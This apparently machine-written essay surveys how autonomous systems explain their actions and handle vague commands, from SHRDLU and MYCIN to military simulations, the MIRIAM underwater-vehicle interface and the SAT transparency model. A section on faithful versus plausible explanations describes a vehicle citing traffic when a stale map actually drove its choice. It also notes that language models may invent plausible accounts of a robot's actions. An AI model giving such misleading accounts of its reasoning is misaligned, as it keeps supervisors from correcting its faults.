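# How autonomous systems explain themselves and how people clarify vague commands to them

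## What a supervised machine must explain and what its supervisor must clarify

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions over an extended task, within goals that a person has set. Its supervisor is the person who gives it the task, watches it and can intervene. Examples of autonomous systems include rovers, drones, driverless cars, some weapons, and programs that book travel or edit files for someone. The supervisor has to find out what the system is doing and why. The system has to determine what the supervisor meant, because people give orders in ordinary language and leave a lot out. Researchers have worked on both problems since the late 1960s, often with military funding.

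### SHRDLU

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970, was an early program that handled both problems in a very small world. It controlled a simulated arm above a table of blocks and pyramids, and a user typed English to it on a teletype. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) credited it with "a simple model of its own mentality", meaning that it could discuss its plans and actions as well as carry them out.

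*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes an annotated dialogue in which the user repeatedly asks the program "why?" The user first asks when it picked up a green pyramid, and it answers that it did so while stacking three blocks. The user types "why?" and the program replies "to get rid of it". The user keeps asking, and each new answer gives the reason for the previous one: to clean off the red cube, to put that cube on a large green one, to build the stack, and finally because the user had asked for it.

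The program composed these answers from a record of its goals. Suppose the command is to grasp block B1 while the hand holds B2. The goal of grasping B1 leads to the subgoal of getting rid of B2, which leads to putting B2 on the table, which leads to moving the hand. When asked why it put B2 on the table, the program finds the goal one level up and prints "to get rid of it". When asked "why" again, it goes up another level, to grasping B1. For a "how" question, it lists the goals directly below the one in question.

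When the same user typed "grasp the pyramid" in a scene with three pyramids, SHRDLU replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. Winograd had written the meaning of "the" as a procedure that searches for one object the context singles out, and here the search found none. Three sentences later the user asked what was holding up "the pyramid", and the program answered at once because its previous answer had mentioned a blue pyramid.

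A clarification request is a question a system asks to settle what a command means. When a user asked SHRDLU how many things were "on top of" green cubes, it printed two readings, directly on the surface or anywhere above it, and let the user choose. When the word "it" could refer to two things, the program stated which one it assumed and went ahead without asking.

It explained much less about its failures. When the user told it to stack up two pyramids, it tried, failed and printed "I can't" without giving a reason. Just before, the user had asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, and it had answered "I don't know". Winograd comments that the program could not examine its own procedures, although these determined what it could do. The dialogue was also a demonstration, not a test. Winograd told an interviewer in 1991 that he had worked it through line by line and had never tried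 to make the program fit for other people to use.

### The questions a supervisor asks

Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, use a household example to distinguish the questions a person might ask a robot. A man asks his robot for a cold fizzy drink, and the robot heads for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. He may ask what it is doing (fetching a drink from the pantry) or how that will get him a cold one (it will pour the drink into a cup and add ice). If he asks why, the robot can correctly give a cause (his younger brother drank the cold one this morning) or a purpose (to leave him a cold drink for when he goes out later). Nearly all of SHRDLU's answers gave a purpose.

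He asks because he expected the robot to go to the refrigerator. That expectation was part of his mental model of the robot, meaning his beliefs about how it works and what it will do next. Sakai and Nagai conclude that a robot must estimate the user's model, compare it with whatever drives its own behaviour, and explain the difference. A complete explanation would overwhelm the listener. An accurate mental model also helps people calibrate their trust, which means relying on a system as far as its reliability in the situation warrants.

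Many "why" questions imply an alternative. A contrastive question states it, asking why the system took one action rather than another. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) describes an example with a wheeled rover that patrols a store of radioactive waste. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, the rover detects an obstacle and drives to Waypoint C. The operator asks why it went to C instead of B. To answer, the system needs the sensor reading, the belief it formed from that reading, and the rule against collisions. A list of goals like SHRDLU's would not be enough, because both waypoints serve the goal of inspecting the store. The design therefore sends all of the rover's information through the component that makes decisions, where a second component, the explainer, can store it.

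A record alone can't answer questions about the future, so Luckcuck and colleagues propose a "dry run". Suppose a nuclear inspector asks why the rover can't go to Waypoint X. The explainer passes the instruction to go there to the decision-making component without letting the rover move. It then uses the resulting refusal to explain that the map places X closer to a storage drum than the rover may go. Inspectors could check safety rules one by one this way, in simulation, before anyone connects the software to a robot. The exchanges with the rover are worked examples on paper, since the design had not yet been implemented.

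| Question | As an operator might put it to the rover | What the system needs in order to answer |
|---|---|---|
| What are you doing? | Where are you heading? | The current action and the goal it serves |
| Why? | Why are you taking readings there? | The chain of goals and the beliefs that triggered them |
| Why not something else? | Why C instead of B? | The option it dropped, with the reason |
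| What will you do next? | Where do you go after C? | The rest of the plan |
| What if? | What would you do if radiation rose at C? | A way to run its decision-making on an imagined situation |

Sakai and Nagai regard "why" as probably the hardest and most important of these. People who might live with a robot seem to disagree. In *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) showed 100 online participants short videos and written reports of household robots at work, and collected 1,893 questions from them. The most common categories were details of how the robot carried out the task (21.4%) and the robot's capabilities (12.6%). When participants rated how much each question mattered to them, questions about hypothetical situations and about how the robot makes sure it is acting correctly scored highest. Why-questions ranked eleventh of twelve categories.

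I would not read too much into the ranking for supervisors, because... 

each participant rated only their own questions, after watching about half a minute of someone else's robot. A person who answers for what a machine does may care more about its reasons. Another result looks likelier to carry over: novices asked more about plain facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about how it would cope with difficulties.

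### How commands fail

An ambiguous command, such as "Grasp the pyramid", has several distinct readings. An underspecified command leaves out something the system needs. "Drive forward" has only one reading, but a robot cannot act on it without a distance. When a command is ambiguous, the system can list the readings, as SHRDLU did with "on top of". When a value is missing, it has to ask an open question or pick a default and announce it. Some gaps are deliberate. "Pick up a big red block" lets the system choose the block, so asking which one would waste the user's time.

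Other commands are clear but impossible to carry out, like stacking two pyramids. If the machine simply refuses, the supervisor has to guess whether to rephrase the order, remove an obstacle or give up. *CLARA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for telling such commands from ambiguous ones, for robots that take orders through a large language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it). The method estimates the model's uncertainty about a command and treats the command as clear if the model is certain. Otherwise, the model uses a description of the robot's situation to classify the command as ambiguous or infeasible, and if it is ambiguous, the system asks the user a question. *Take That for Me* (2025) describes a robot that first tries to work out which object the speaker means and asks only if it fails.

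Circumstances can also change after a command is given. The rover's order to drive to Waypoint B was clear, complete and feasible until the obstacle appeared. Analysing the wording would not have revealed this problem, and the three labels of Park and colleagues do not cover it because they describe a command in one scene at one moment. The rover in the waste store detected the change itself, but often the supervisor learns of a change first, perhaps that a road has closed or that nobody needs the delivery any more. The supervisor then has to tell the machine, which needs a way to receive new information partway through a task.

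### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose a delivery vehicle takes the longer, eastern road to a depot because its map still marks the western road as closed for repairs that ended yesterday. Its supervisor asks why it went east. "The eastern road has less traffic at this hour" is a plausible explanation because she finds it convincing. It may even be true, but traffic played no part in the decision. "My map marks the western road as closed" is a faithful explanation because it names the factor that produced the decision, and it lets her correct the map. If she hears only the plausible explanation, she won't know the map is wrong, and she will wrongly expect the vehicle to go west when traffic is light.

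When a user asked SHRDLU why it had dropped a block that it had never dropped, the program found no such event in its memory and gave no explanation. This check guarded against one kind of invented explanation. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a language model without access to a robot's logs may invent plausible answers unrelated to what the robot did. Listeners may be slow to notice, since people commonly believe that a robot does not lie and that what it knows is correct, as Sakai and Nagai observe.

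### What MYCIN's rules explained

The developers of MYCIN found that faithfulness is not enough either. MYCIN was a Stanford program of the 1970s that identified the bacteria behind severe infections and recommended antibiotics. It held several hundred if-then rules from medical experts and questioned the physician to find out which applied. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the physician, asked whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, types WHY. MYCIN prints that the answer will help to determine the category of the organism, followed by Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions already hold, since the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard stain), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8 on MYCIN's scale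 of certainty) that the organism belongs to the enterobacteria.

If the physician asks WHY again, MYCIN shows the next rule in the chain, which uses the category to identify the organism. HOW follows the chain in the opposite direction. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the point about oxygen, it cites Rule 027. For the stain, it answers only "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

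These answers came from a history tree, which recorded every goal, the rules MYCIN tried for it, and which of those rules failed and why. When MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion, it could therefore explain why by naming what had blocked the rules leading to it. This partly answers a contrastive question.

Clancey, who had tried to teach medical students from the same rules, describes what was missing in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule forbids tetracycline for patients under eight because the drug settles in growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but the program contained none of this explanation. A physician who knows only the rule can obey or ignore it, but can't weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection. Asking the experts for the missing reasons was not enough, since physicians often could not say why the rules they followed were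 correct.

MYCIN could not explain its strategy either. The rule writers had ordered the conditions so that the program asked whether a patient had meningitis before it asked whether the meningitis was bacterial, but they had not recorded why. The order of the rules often had no significance, because MYCIN tried them by number and they were numbered in the order people had typed them in. A faithful answer to "why did you ask about alcoholism before steroids?" might be that one rule had a lower number than another, which would teach a student nothing about medicine.

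### Explainable agency

MYCIN gave advice on one problem at a time. A robot on a mission makes plans, acts on them for hours and changes them when things go wrong. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, gave the name explainable agency to the ability of such an agent to account for its decisions and the reasoning behind them. Their example is a military robot that plans and carries out a mission, then gives a summary and answers its supervisor's questions in a debriefing. They ask for four abilities:

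- The agent explains the choices it made while planning: which alternatives it considered, what it expected from each, and why it preferred the one it took.
- It reports the actions it carried out, in outline or in detail as the listener wishes, and relates them to its inferences, goals and plans.
- It explains where events departed from the plan and how it adapted. On request it also proposes what would have been better in hindsight, and what it would have done in other circumstances.
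- It puts all this in terms of beliefs, goals and activities that people recognise, whatever form the information takes inside the machine.

To explain itself, an agent needs three components. The first is a set of representations that can express its plans, the choices it faced, the criteria it applied, and the objects and actions in its surroundings. The second is an episodic memory, which stores particular experiences: the options it weighed, its reasons for choosing among them, what it then did, and the surprises that made it revise the plan. The third is a way to query that memory, so that it can interpret a question, find the relevant records and report them intelligibly. If the question is ambiguous, the agent may have to ask for clarification.

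The definition suits a robot that works alone and reports afterwards. Langley and colleagues deliberately chose that setting, which they considered harder than explaining single choices as they arise. A supervisor who may have to intervene needs answers during the task, and these often need to be short. Luckcuck and colleagues point out that a detailed explanation in an emergency can use up the time needed to avert it. The definition also assumes that the agent's reasons exist in a form it can store. Langley and colleagues concede that the shift to statistical learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data, has made this harder.

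Langley and colleagues suggest evaluating explanations by asking people how clear and suitable the answers are and how far they trust the agent. A more objective measure they propose is whether people can predict, after talking to the agent, what it will do in new situations. The delivery vehicle's story about traffic might get good ratings, but people who believed it would wrongly predict what the vehicle would do when traffic was light. In 2017 Langley and colleagues knew of no work that met all four of their criteria. The closest they found were two military simulations, from 1994 and 2004, whose computer-controlled pilots and soldiers answered questions about their missions.

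## A simulated fighter pilot and simulated soldiers that answer questions after a mission

Armed forces use simulations to train people and try out tactics, and computer programs play many of the pilots and soldiers in them. The programs should behave as people would in the same situation, but an observer can't easily check this by watching. A simulated pilot may turn the right way for a bad reason and then turn the wrong way next time. Real pilots describe what happened and justify their main decisions in a debriefing after a mission. *Agents that Learn to Explain Themselves* (Johnson, 1994) describes Debrief, a program that let people question a simulated pilot in much the same way.

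### Rerunning a decision

The pilot was TacAir-Soar, a program that flew simulated fighters. In Johnson's example, it patrols a loop until its radar picks up a bogey (an unidentified aircraft). An E2C, a plane that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol. Afterwards, the user asks for a description of the mission, and Debrief prints a summary. The user can click on any statement in it, such as "I started using my weapons", and ask why.

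MYCIN would have answered by printing the rules it had used. Johnson considered such answers too full of programming detail and too short on reasons, and TacAir-Soar applied over 6,000 rules in a typical run. Debrief looked for the reasons by experiment. It could do this because TacAir-Soar ran on Soar, a general system for building problem-solving programs out of if-then rules. Soar describes the current situation as a set of attributes with values, and its rules choose the next action from that description. The method has five steps:

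1. During the mission, Debrief stores each decision that the developers have marked as explainable, together with every attribute value that has changed since the last stored decision.
2. When the user asks about a decision, Debrief uses these records to rebuild the situation in which the pilot made it.
3. It cuts this copy off from the simulator's sensors and controls and lets the pilot's own rules choose again. Johnson calls this a mental simulation. If the rules do not choose the same action, the action may have altered the situation before Debrief stored it, so Debrief tries a mixture of this situation and the one before.
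4. It removes one attribute and reruns the choice. If the attribute is an object with attributes of its own, like the bogey, and it proves to matter, Debrief tests those too.
5. It keeps the attributes whose removal changed the choice and gives them as the reasons.

When the pilot started using its weapons, it had already decided to intercept the bogey and had just chosen its path. The first rerun confirmed that the rules would produce the same choice to use weapons. Debrief then needed seven more runs on altered copies of the situation, two to find that the bogey mattered and five to find which of its attributes did. The choice had depended on these facts: the bogey was the main threat, the pilot knew it was hostile, the pilot had contact with it and had settled on an intercept path, and the rules of engagement, which set out when a fighter may attack, allowed the pilot to fire.

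Debrief needed only seven runs, despite the many attributes in the description, because Soar learns as it works. After the first rerun, Soar stored a new rule linking the result to the attributes that had led to the choice. If Debrief then removed an attribute that played no part, the new rule still applied and gave the answer without another run. Debrief could not find the important attributes by reading this rule, because Soar's designers had deliberately kept programs from inspecting their own rules, just as people can't inspect their own memory processes. The stored rules also applied to similar decisions later. Johnson saw them speed up the explanation of a single mission but had not yet measured the effect from one mission to the next.

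Whenever removing an attribute in these runs changed the choice, Debrief also stored the action that the rules picked instead and the situation that led to it. Below the reasons for using weapons, it listed flying toward the bogey to reduce the distance as an action the pilot might have taken in slightly different circumstances. This partly answers a contrastive question, but the alternative comes from the reruns and may not be the one the user had in mind.

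Users could also question the reasons. When a user asked why the pilot believed that its rules of engagement allowed an attack, Debrief looked for the moment in the mission when the pilot had formed that belief and tested the step that produced it. The answer gave three factors: the bogey was known to be hostile, the pilot had identified it electronically, and the E2C had confirmed the identification.

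Johnson added this type of question after showing Debrief to fighter pilots of the US Naval Reserve, who repeatedly wanted to challenge statements in its explanations. He reports that the explanations were extremely helpful for checking the simulated pilot's behaviour and building confidence in it. The pilots did not much mind Debrief's clumsy English, since they mainly wanted to understand how TacAir-Soar reached its decisions. By then Debrief had over 1,700 rules and could describe or explain 66 types of event in fights between one fighter and one or two opponents. Johnson gives no figures from the sessions with the pilots, so it is unclear how many faults the explanations helped anyone find, or whether the added confidence was deserved.

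### Reasons that Debrief could miss

Debrief's explanations are probably faithful, because the rules that made the original decision also make the choice in every rerun. However, the explanations still depend on the rebuilt situation. The developers had to list the attributes for Debrief to store, and its explanations could not include any attribute they left out.

Choices that depended on something being absent were harder to explain. For example, a pilot might fire partly because no friendly aircraft is near the target. The description of the situation may then contain no attribute for Debrief to remove, and Soar's learning could not always trace a choice back to such an absence. Johnson suggests recording the absence as an explicit value such as "unknown", which Soar programmers already did for other purposes. Debrief can then test it like any other value, but only if the programmer anticipated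 that absence.

Removing one attribute at a time can also miss reasons when each is sufficient on its own. If the electronic identification and the E2C's report had each been enough to clear the pilot to attack, removing either one would not have changed the decision, and Debrief would have listed neither. In Johnson's example the pilot needed both, so Debrief listed both.

Taylor, Knudsen and Holt (2006) write in *Explaining Agent Behavior* that Debrief was also tightly coupled to the pilot program and hindered its performance. They built a separate program that observed TacAir-Soar from outside. It reconstructed the pilot's reasons from facts about aircraft and weapons, the designers' account of why the pilot had each goal, and a record of the pilot's goals and perceptions. This explainer did not interfere with the pilot, but it had no direct access to the pilot's decisions.

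Taylor and colleagues tested their program on six software testers and six engineers who built simulated forces. Everyone watched recordings of three intercepts. In one the pilot did everything correctly, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed. Half the participants had a display with explanations and half had a simpler one.

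Most people in both groups noticed mistakes that were visible in the simulated pilot's flying. Other mistakes were hardly visible, because the pilot did the right thing, or nearly the right thing, for the wrong reasons. People who saw explanations detected these mistakes much more consistently. This is encouraging, because such mistakes make simulated pilots hard to check by watching, but each group had only six people. The display with explanations also showed the pilot's goals and the enemy's range and bearing, so the explanations may not account for the whole difference.

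### Full Spectrum Command

Ten years after Debrief, *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) described Full Spectrum Command, a training game for infantry captains that the University of Southern California and a commercial game studio developed for the US Army. The player commands about 120 simulated soldiers in a virtual copy of an urban training site at Fort Benning, Georgia. Part of the game summarises events and answers questions about the soldiers. *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Core, Lane and colleagues, 2006) credits van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso with coining the term "explainable artificial intelligence" for this part.

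The captain gives orders to platoons, and the program works out what each soldier must do. If the order is to clear a building, the program assigns one squad to secure the perimeter and several others to assault the building. It then divides the assault into floors and rooms until every soldier has somewhere to move. Soldiers also take cover and return fire without orders. With so many steps between the order and the behaviour, van Lent and colleagues feared that players would feel their orders made no difference, or would blame the program for failures their own orders had caused.

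Players could look into this during the after-action review, the discussion that follows every Army training exercise. The review is meant to let soldiers discover for themselves what happened and why, according to the Army definition that Lane, Core and colleagues cite in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Training and Tutoring*. After a live exercise, trainees can question the soldiers who took part, including those who played the enemy. Full Spectrum Command instead gave players a replay they could pause and rewind. They could click on a friendly soldier and choose a question from a menu.

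The answers came from a log that the game kept during each mission. The game added an entry whenever a soldier fired at someone, the player or the program created or changed a unit, a unit received a task, or a task's status changed. A mission lasting half an hour to two hours produced thousands or tens of thousands of entries. Before the review, the program marked nine types of key event from the log on a timeline. Six were deaths and injuries, counted separately for friendly soldiers, enemy soldiers and civilians. The other three were a unit's first contact with the enemy and the start and completion of a platoon's task. When the player stopped the replay and picked a question, the program filled in a prepared sentence with the details for that moment.

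| Question on the menu | What the answer contained |
|---|---|
| What is the platoon's mission? | The platoon's task and the steps that make it up |
| What is the platoon's mission status? | Whether the task and each step were active, waiting or complete |
| How is the platoon task organized? | The squads and the number of soldiers in each |
| How many soldiers are in the platoon? | The total, with the numbers killed and wounded |
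| What is the platoon's ammo status? | A colour code for the ammunition left, by type of weapon |

None of the five questions lets a player ask for a reason. A player who learns that a squad is securing the perimeter as part of clearing a building can work out why the squad is standing outside. But the program did not rerun decisions as Debrief did, so it could not show which facts had affected a decision or what the soldiers would otherwise have done.

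Early versions also answered questions about squads and fire teams, the four-soldier groups within a squad. Van Lent and colleagues removed these answers because a company commander should concentrate on platoons and because the answers exposed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. The mismatches existed because experts disagreed about how to interpret the doctrine and the developers had limited time, and nobody could spot them by watching the soldiers move. Removing the answers kept trainees from picking up incorrect procedures, but it also took away the easiest way for an instructor to find the errors. The Navy's experts had wanted Debrief for this kind of checking.

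The program also could not explain why its procedures existed. It stored the fact that a platoon secures the perimeter before it assaults the building, but not why. MYCIN's rules had the same gap. Van Lent and colleagues thought writing a reason into every task by hand was too laborious. They preferred to have a planner derive the soldiers' behaviour from basic principles, so that the reasons would come from the same source as the behaviour.

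The Army Research Institute evaluated the game in 2003. Of the soldiers who had used it in the course for infantry captains, 60% thought it had high training value and 18% thought it had little or none. The evaluation was not designed to test the explanations, and its results did not mention them. It therefore remained unknown whether the five questions were the ones captains wanted to ask or if they learned anything from the answers.

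### What a log leaves out

Van Lent's group at the university then built an explainer that could work with more than one simulation. Gomboc, Solomon and colleagues (2005) connected it to Full Spectrum Command and to the OneSAF Objective System, another military simulator, and describe the results in *Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*.

The log of Full Spectrum Command had gaps that nobody had noticed while the menu was short. The log left out the captain's plan, although the game stored it. It recorded a soldier's position only when something else happened, such as a shot or a new task, so the program usually could not determine where a soldier was between those events. The developers had to change the game's code to record what they needed.

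Even accurate log entries could be misleading. In one extract, the program creates a task for a unit and then fills in its details through four updates within two thousandths of a second. An explainer that treated each update as a new decision would report that the unit had changed its plan four times. Gomboc and colleagues point out that a unit might really change its plan repeatedly later in a mission, and the explainer would have trouble telling the two cases apart. They recommend marking the entries that together make up one action.

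They were also doubtful about explaining the soldiers' routes. Neither simulator logged its route planning, and even a complete log might not have helped much, because the search method that computes a route has little in common with how a person picks one.

Lane and colleagues give a sample conversation with the new explainer. A trainee asks Gligoric, an enemy soldier, about his health, and he says he is unhurt. The trainee skips forward almost two minutes. Gligoric now says that he is withdrawing and, when asked about his health again, that he has been killed in action. The trainee suspects that an American fire team shot him, rewinds, and asks its leader, Private Evans, what he is shooting at. Evans gives a position 125 metres from a door of the post office. The trainee has to work out whether the target was Gligoric. Debrief's users could click on a decision and ask for the reason, but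 here the trainee must know whom to question, about which moment, and what to ask, so Lane and colleagues planned an automated tutor to guide the search.

### Adding the missing reasons

Gomboc and colleagues listed the questions their explainer could answer, and none of them was a "why" question. They traced this to the way the simulators stored behaviour. In OneSAF, a fire team clears a room by moving into position, throwing a grenade and going in. The grenade is meant to suppress enemy fire, but the simulator stored only the sequence of steps. A trainee who asked the soldier why he had thrown it could learn, at best, that throwing a grenade comes before entering.

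Their remedy is to store the soldiers' goals explicitly, along with the preconditions of each action (what must hold before a soldier can take it) and its effects. If the simulator records that a grenade suppresses enemy fire, and that the fire must be suppressed before the team enters, the explainer can give that as the reason for throwing the grenade. It can also find other actions with the same effect and tell the trainee what else the team could have done. Gomboc and colleagues advise developers to build this in from the start, because adding it to a finished simulator would require extensive revision.

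Core and colleagues were working with simulators that other people had built, so they set out three ways to get the information the explainer needs. Some simulators already store goals, preconditions and effects, which the explainer can import automatically. Others use if-then rules to control behaviour. A rule for firing a weapon may combine a real precondition, such as having ammunition, with conditions that only track the program's internal state, so a person has to label the preconditions and effects in each rule before the explainer can import them. If the simulator stores only procedures, such as the steps for clearing a room, an expert must write the missing reasons by hand and update them whenever the behaviour changes. If they aren't updated, the explainer will give reasons for behaviour that no longer exists.

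They tried the approach on a simulated doctor. The student plays an Army captain whose unit is preparing an operation against insurgents, and who has orders to move a clinic out of the neighbourhood. The doctor who runs the clinic does not want to move. In the sample conversation, the student admits that an attack is coming, and the doctor refuses and goes back to his patients. The student can question him afterwards:

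- Asked why the negotiation failed, the doctor answers that he no longer trusted the captain.
- His trust depends partly on whether he feels that he and the captain share common goals. When the student asks why that feeling weakened, he answers that the captain was committing himself to an undesired act.
- Asked what the clinic needs in order to run where it is, he lists supplies, the presence and safety of the patients, the clinic's being there, and neutrality.
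- Asked what could change his neutrality, he names, among other things, having the Americans move the clinic.

The last two answers come from stored preconditions and effects, which Core and colleagues imported almost automatically. The import exposed some errors in the doctor's model of the world, which the team fixed. The student can see from these answers, and from another about who could move the clinic, that local people might move it without compromising the doctor's neutrality. The simulated soldiers in Full Spectrum Command could not have given this kind of information, because it concerns actions that nobody had taken.

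The answers about trust required more manual work. Hundreds of Soar rules governed what the doctor said and decided. Core and colleagues covered only the rules about trust, linking each to an English sentence that explains a single step of reasoning. To cover the rest, they would still have had to label goals, preconditions and effects rule by rule. As of 2006, they had not yet evaluated the explainer and the tutor but planned to do so with the Army Research Institute.

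## An underwater vehicle that answers questions and a squad robot that displays its reasons

Debrief and Full Spectrum Command answered questions after a mission ended. A machine can also explain itself while it is working, either when someone asks or by continuously showing its reasons on a screen. Researchers in Edinburgh tried the first approach with underwater vehicles, and the US Army Research Laboratory tried the second with a simulated robot that carries supplies for infantry.

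### Questions to an underwater vehicle

An autonomous underwater vehicle works out of sight and communicates over links that are slow and often fail. Its operator watches a chart that shows where the vehicle has been and where it should go next. If the vehicle starts to spiral towards the surface, the chart shows the movement but not the reason.

MIRIAM adds a chat window next to the chart. Heriot-Watt University and the company SeeByte developed it with funding from the British defence ministry's research laboratory. An operator can ask about the vehicle's status, plan, past activities and faults, or when it will reach a given place (Hastie, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, *MIRIAM*, 2018). The program also warns the operator, unprompted, of events such as a fault, a low battery or a change of objective, and keeps critical warnings pinned on the screen.

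The program regularly fetches the latest mission data from Neptune, SeeByte's software for controlling the vehicles, and stores them in a database, which it searches when a question arrives. It can follow a conversation to some extent. If the operator asks for the battery level of one vehicle and then types "What about vehicle1?", it gives vehicle1's battery level. The developers first tested MIRIAM in a simulator, and *A Natural Language Interface with Relayed Acoustic Communications* (2018) describes the first trials with a real vehicle.

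For "why" questions, the developers did not extract reasons from Neptune. They got them from a person who knew how the vehicles behave. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explain Yourself*, describe the method:

1. An expert watches videos of missions on the chart display and explains aloud why the vehicle is doing what it does.
2. The developers turn this commentary into a decision tree. A behaviour such as spiralling up branches into its possible reasons, and these branch into more detailed ones.
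3. When an operator asks why the vehicle is doing something, MIRIAM compares the tree with the vehicle's current status and the history of the mission. This leaves the reasons that could apply, each with a probability.
4. MIRIAM puts the reasons into prepared sentences and labels each one with high confidence (above 80%), medium confidence (40% to 80%) or low confidence (below 40%). The developers set these limits with the expert's help.

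In one sample conversation, the user asks why the vehicle is spiralling up. MIRIAM offers two reasons with medium confidence. The vehicle may be surfacing for a GPS fix to get its exact position, or it may be moving to its safe depth of five metres. When the user asks again later, after more data have arrived, MIRIAM gives only the GPS fix, with high confidence. The user then asks why the vehicle needs a fix, and MIRIAM replies that a fix at the start of the survey improves data quality.

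MIRIAM also answers some "why not" questions. In another conversation, the user notices that the vehicle has gone a long time without a GPS fix and asks why. MIRIAM answers that the vehicle is not allowed to take one on the way to its next point, a constraint the user could not have seen on the chart.

The prepared sentences make the answers repetitive, but the customers are armed forces and energy companies, which already use fixed phrases in their procedures and did not want the wording to vary. Users also told the developers informally that phrases like "it is likely" might lower their confidence in the system.

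### Reasons from an outside expert

MIRIAM's explanations give the expert's reasons, which may not be the vehicle's. Debrief reran the simulated pilot's own rules to find out what had affected a decision. MIRIAM explains a decision without checking the software that made it, so its explanations are faithful only where the expert understood that software correctly.

If a software fault sends the vehicle to the surface just as it reaches the survey area, MIRIAM might give a GPS fix as the reason, with high confidence, because the tree links surfacing at that point to a GPS fix. The confidence level reflects how well the situation fits the expert's account, not the chance that the account is wrong or incomplete. The tree can also go out of date when SeeByte changes the vehicle's software, just as the reasons that experts wrote by hand for simulated soldiers could go out of date.

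Chiyah Garcia and colleagues argue that the method works with any kind of control software, including neural networks, whose internal workings people can't easily read. They add that its explanations use operators' terms, because the expert is an operator too. They therefore expect the explanations to fit what operators already believe about the vehicles, and to be useful in training. They concede that this would not hold for a household robot, whose users and designers think about it very differently. The tree can also give a provisional answer when only part of the vehicle's data has arrived.

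This argument is reasonable for routine behaviour, which an experienced operator can usually interpret correctly. It is much weaker for malfunctions, when the supervisor most needs to know the real cause. An explanation that fits what operators already believe also can't correct them if they are wrong. The developers' published study did not compare the expert's reasons with the decisions Neptune had made, so it is unknown how often they agreed.

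### How much to explain

In *Explainable Autonomy*, Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018) tested how many reasons to give and in how much detail. They recruited 21 people who worked with software for underwater vehicles, including operators and engineers, and divided them into three groups of seven. Everyone watched the same three videos of a mission with a chat running beside the chart, but the explanations in the chat differed between groups.

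One group saw every possible reason in detail, for example that the vehicle was taking a GPS fix at the start of the survey to improve the data. Another saw only the most likely reason, in the same detail. The last group saw every possible reason in brief, such as "The vehicle is doing a GPS fix". After each video, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much the explanations had helped them understand the vehicles, and at the end they filled in a questionnaire about trust.

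| Explanations | Helped me understand how the vehicles work | Helped me understand what they were doing | Worth reading | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All reasons, detailed | 5.05 | 5.57 | 5.76 | 77% |
| One reason, detailed | 4.81 | 5.19 | 5.62 | 68% |
| All reasons, brief | 5.57 | 6.14 | 6.24 | 72% |

Brief explanations with all the reasons scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the two questions about understanding. The differences in trust and in whether the explanations were worth reading could have been due to chance.

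Giving one reason caused a problem in the second video, where the most likely reason changed between the operator's first and second questions. People who had seen only one reason saw MIRIAM replace it with another, while the other groups had already seen the later reason on the list. But in the one-reason group, the ratings for how the vehicles work rose from video to video, and by the third video they were the highest of all. Three short videos can't show which style would work best over a long mission.

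An earlier study of a song recommender found that full and detailed explanations worked best. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggest that their participants did not need the details because they knew the vehicles well. These participants had rated their own understanding above 6 out of 7 before the videos, and a trainee who knows less might need the longer explanation.

The evidence is also thin. The participants said how much the explanations had helped them, but nobody tested what they had learned. The analysis appears to pool each person's ratings of the three videos, which makes 21 people look like a larger sample. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), a later paper on MIRIAM by its developers, reports that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' mental models.

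### Three levels of transparency

MIRIAM's explanations help only if the operator notices something odd and asks about it. With a continuous display, the operator doesn't have to ask, but the designer has to decide in advance what to show. In *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed a model for this decision, usually called the SAT model.

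Situation awareness is a psychological term for how well a person perceives what is going on, understands it, and can predict what will happen next. The SAT model has one level of information to support each of these:

- **Level 1:** what the system is doing, including its current state, goals and plans.
- **Level 2:** why it is doing this, including its reasoning and the constraints it has taken into account.
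- **Level 3:** what it expects to happen, including the likely consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain these predictions are.

A supervisor needs level 2 partly because she may have information the system lacks. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that plans around three constraints, and an operator whose intelligence reports show that one no longer matters. She can tell the system to ignore that constraint and plan again if she can see all three, but if she sees only the plan, she may not realise that a better one exists.

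The levels cover most of the questions an operator might ask the rover in the radioactive waste store, but none specifically requires the display to show the options a system rejected, so an operator who wonders "why not the other road?" may have to work out the answer from the constraints.

### The Autonomous Squad Member

The Army laboratory applied the model to the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robotic mule that carries supplies for soldiers on foot and finds its own way to a rally point. The robot has competing motives, such as completing the mission and saving resources for later. It ranks them based on its supplies, the results of its past actions, and what it perceives of its surroundings and squad. It then chooses an action, such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover, and predicts how that action will affect its resources.

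A small panel in the corner of the display shows the robot's plan, its main motive and the outcome it predicts. The panel uses icons so that soldiers can read it at a glance, and the designers tested these icons with users. The display also shows the robot's estimate of what the squad is doing, so soldiers can notice when that estimate is wrong.

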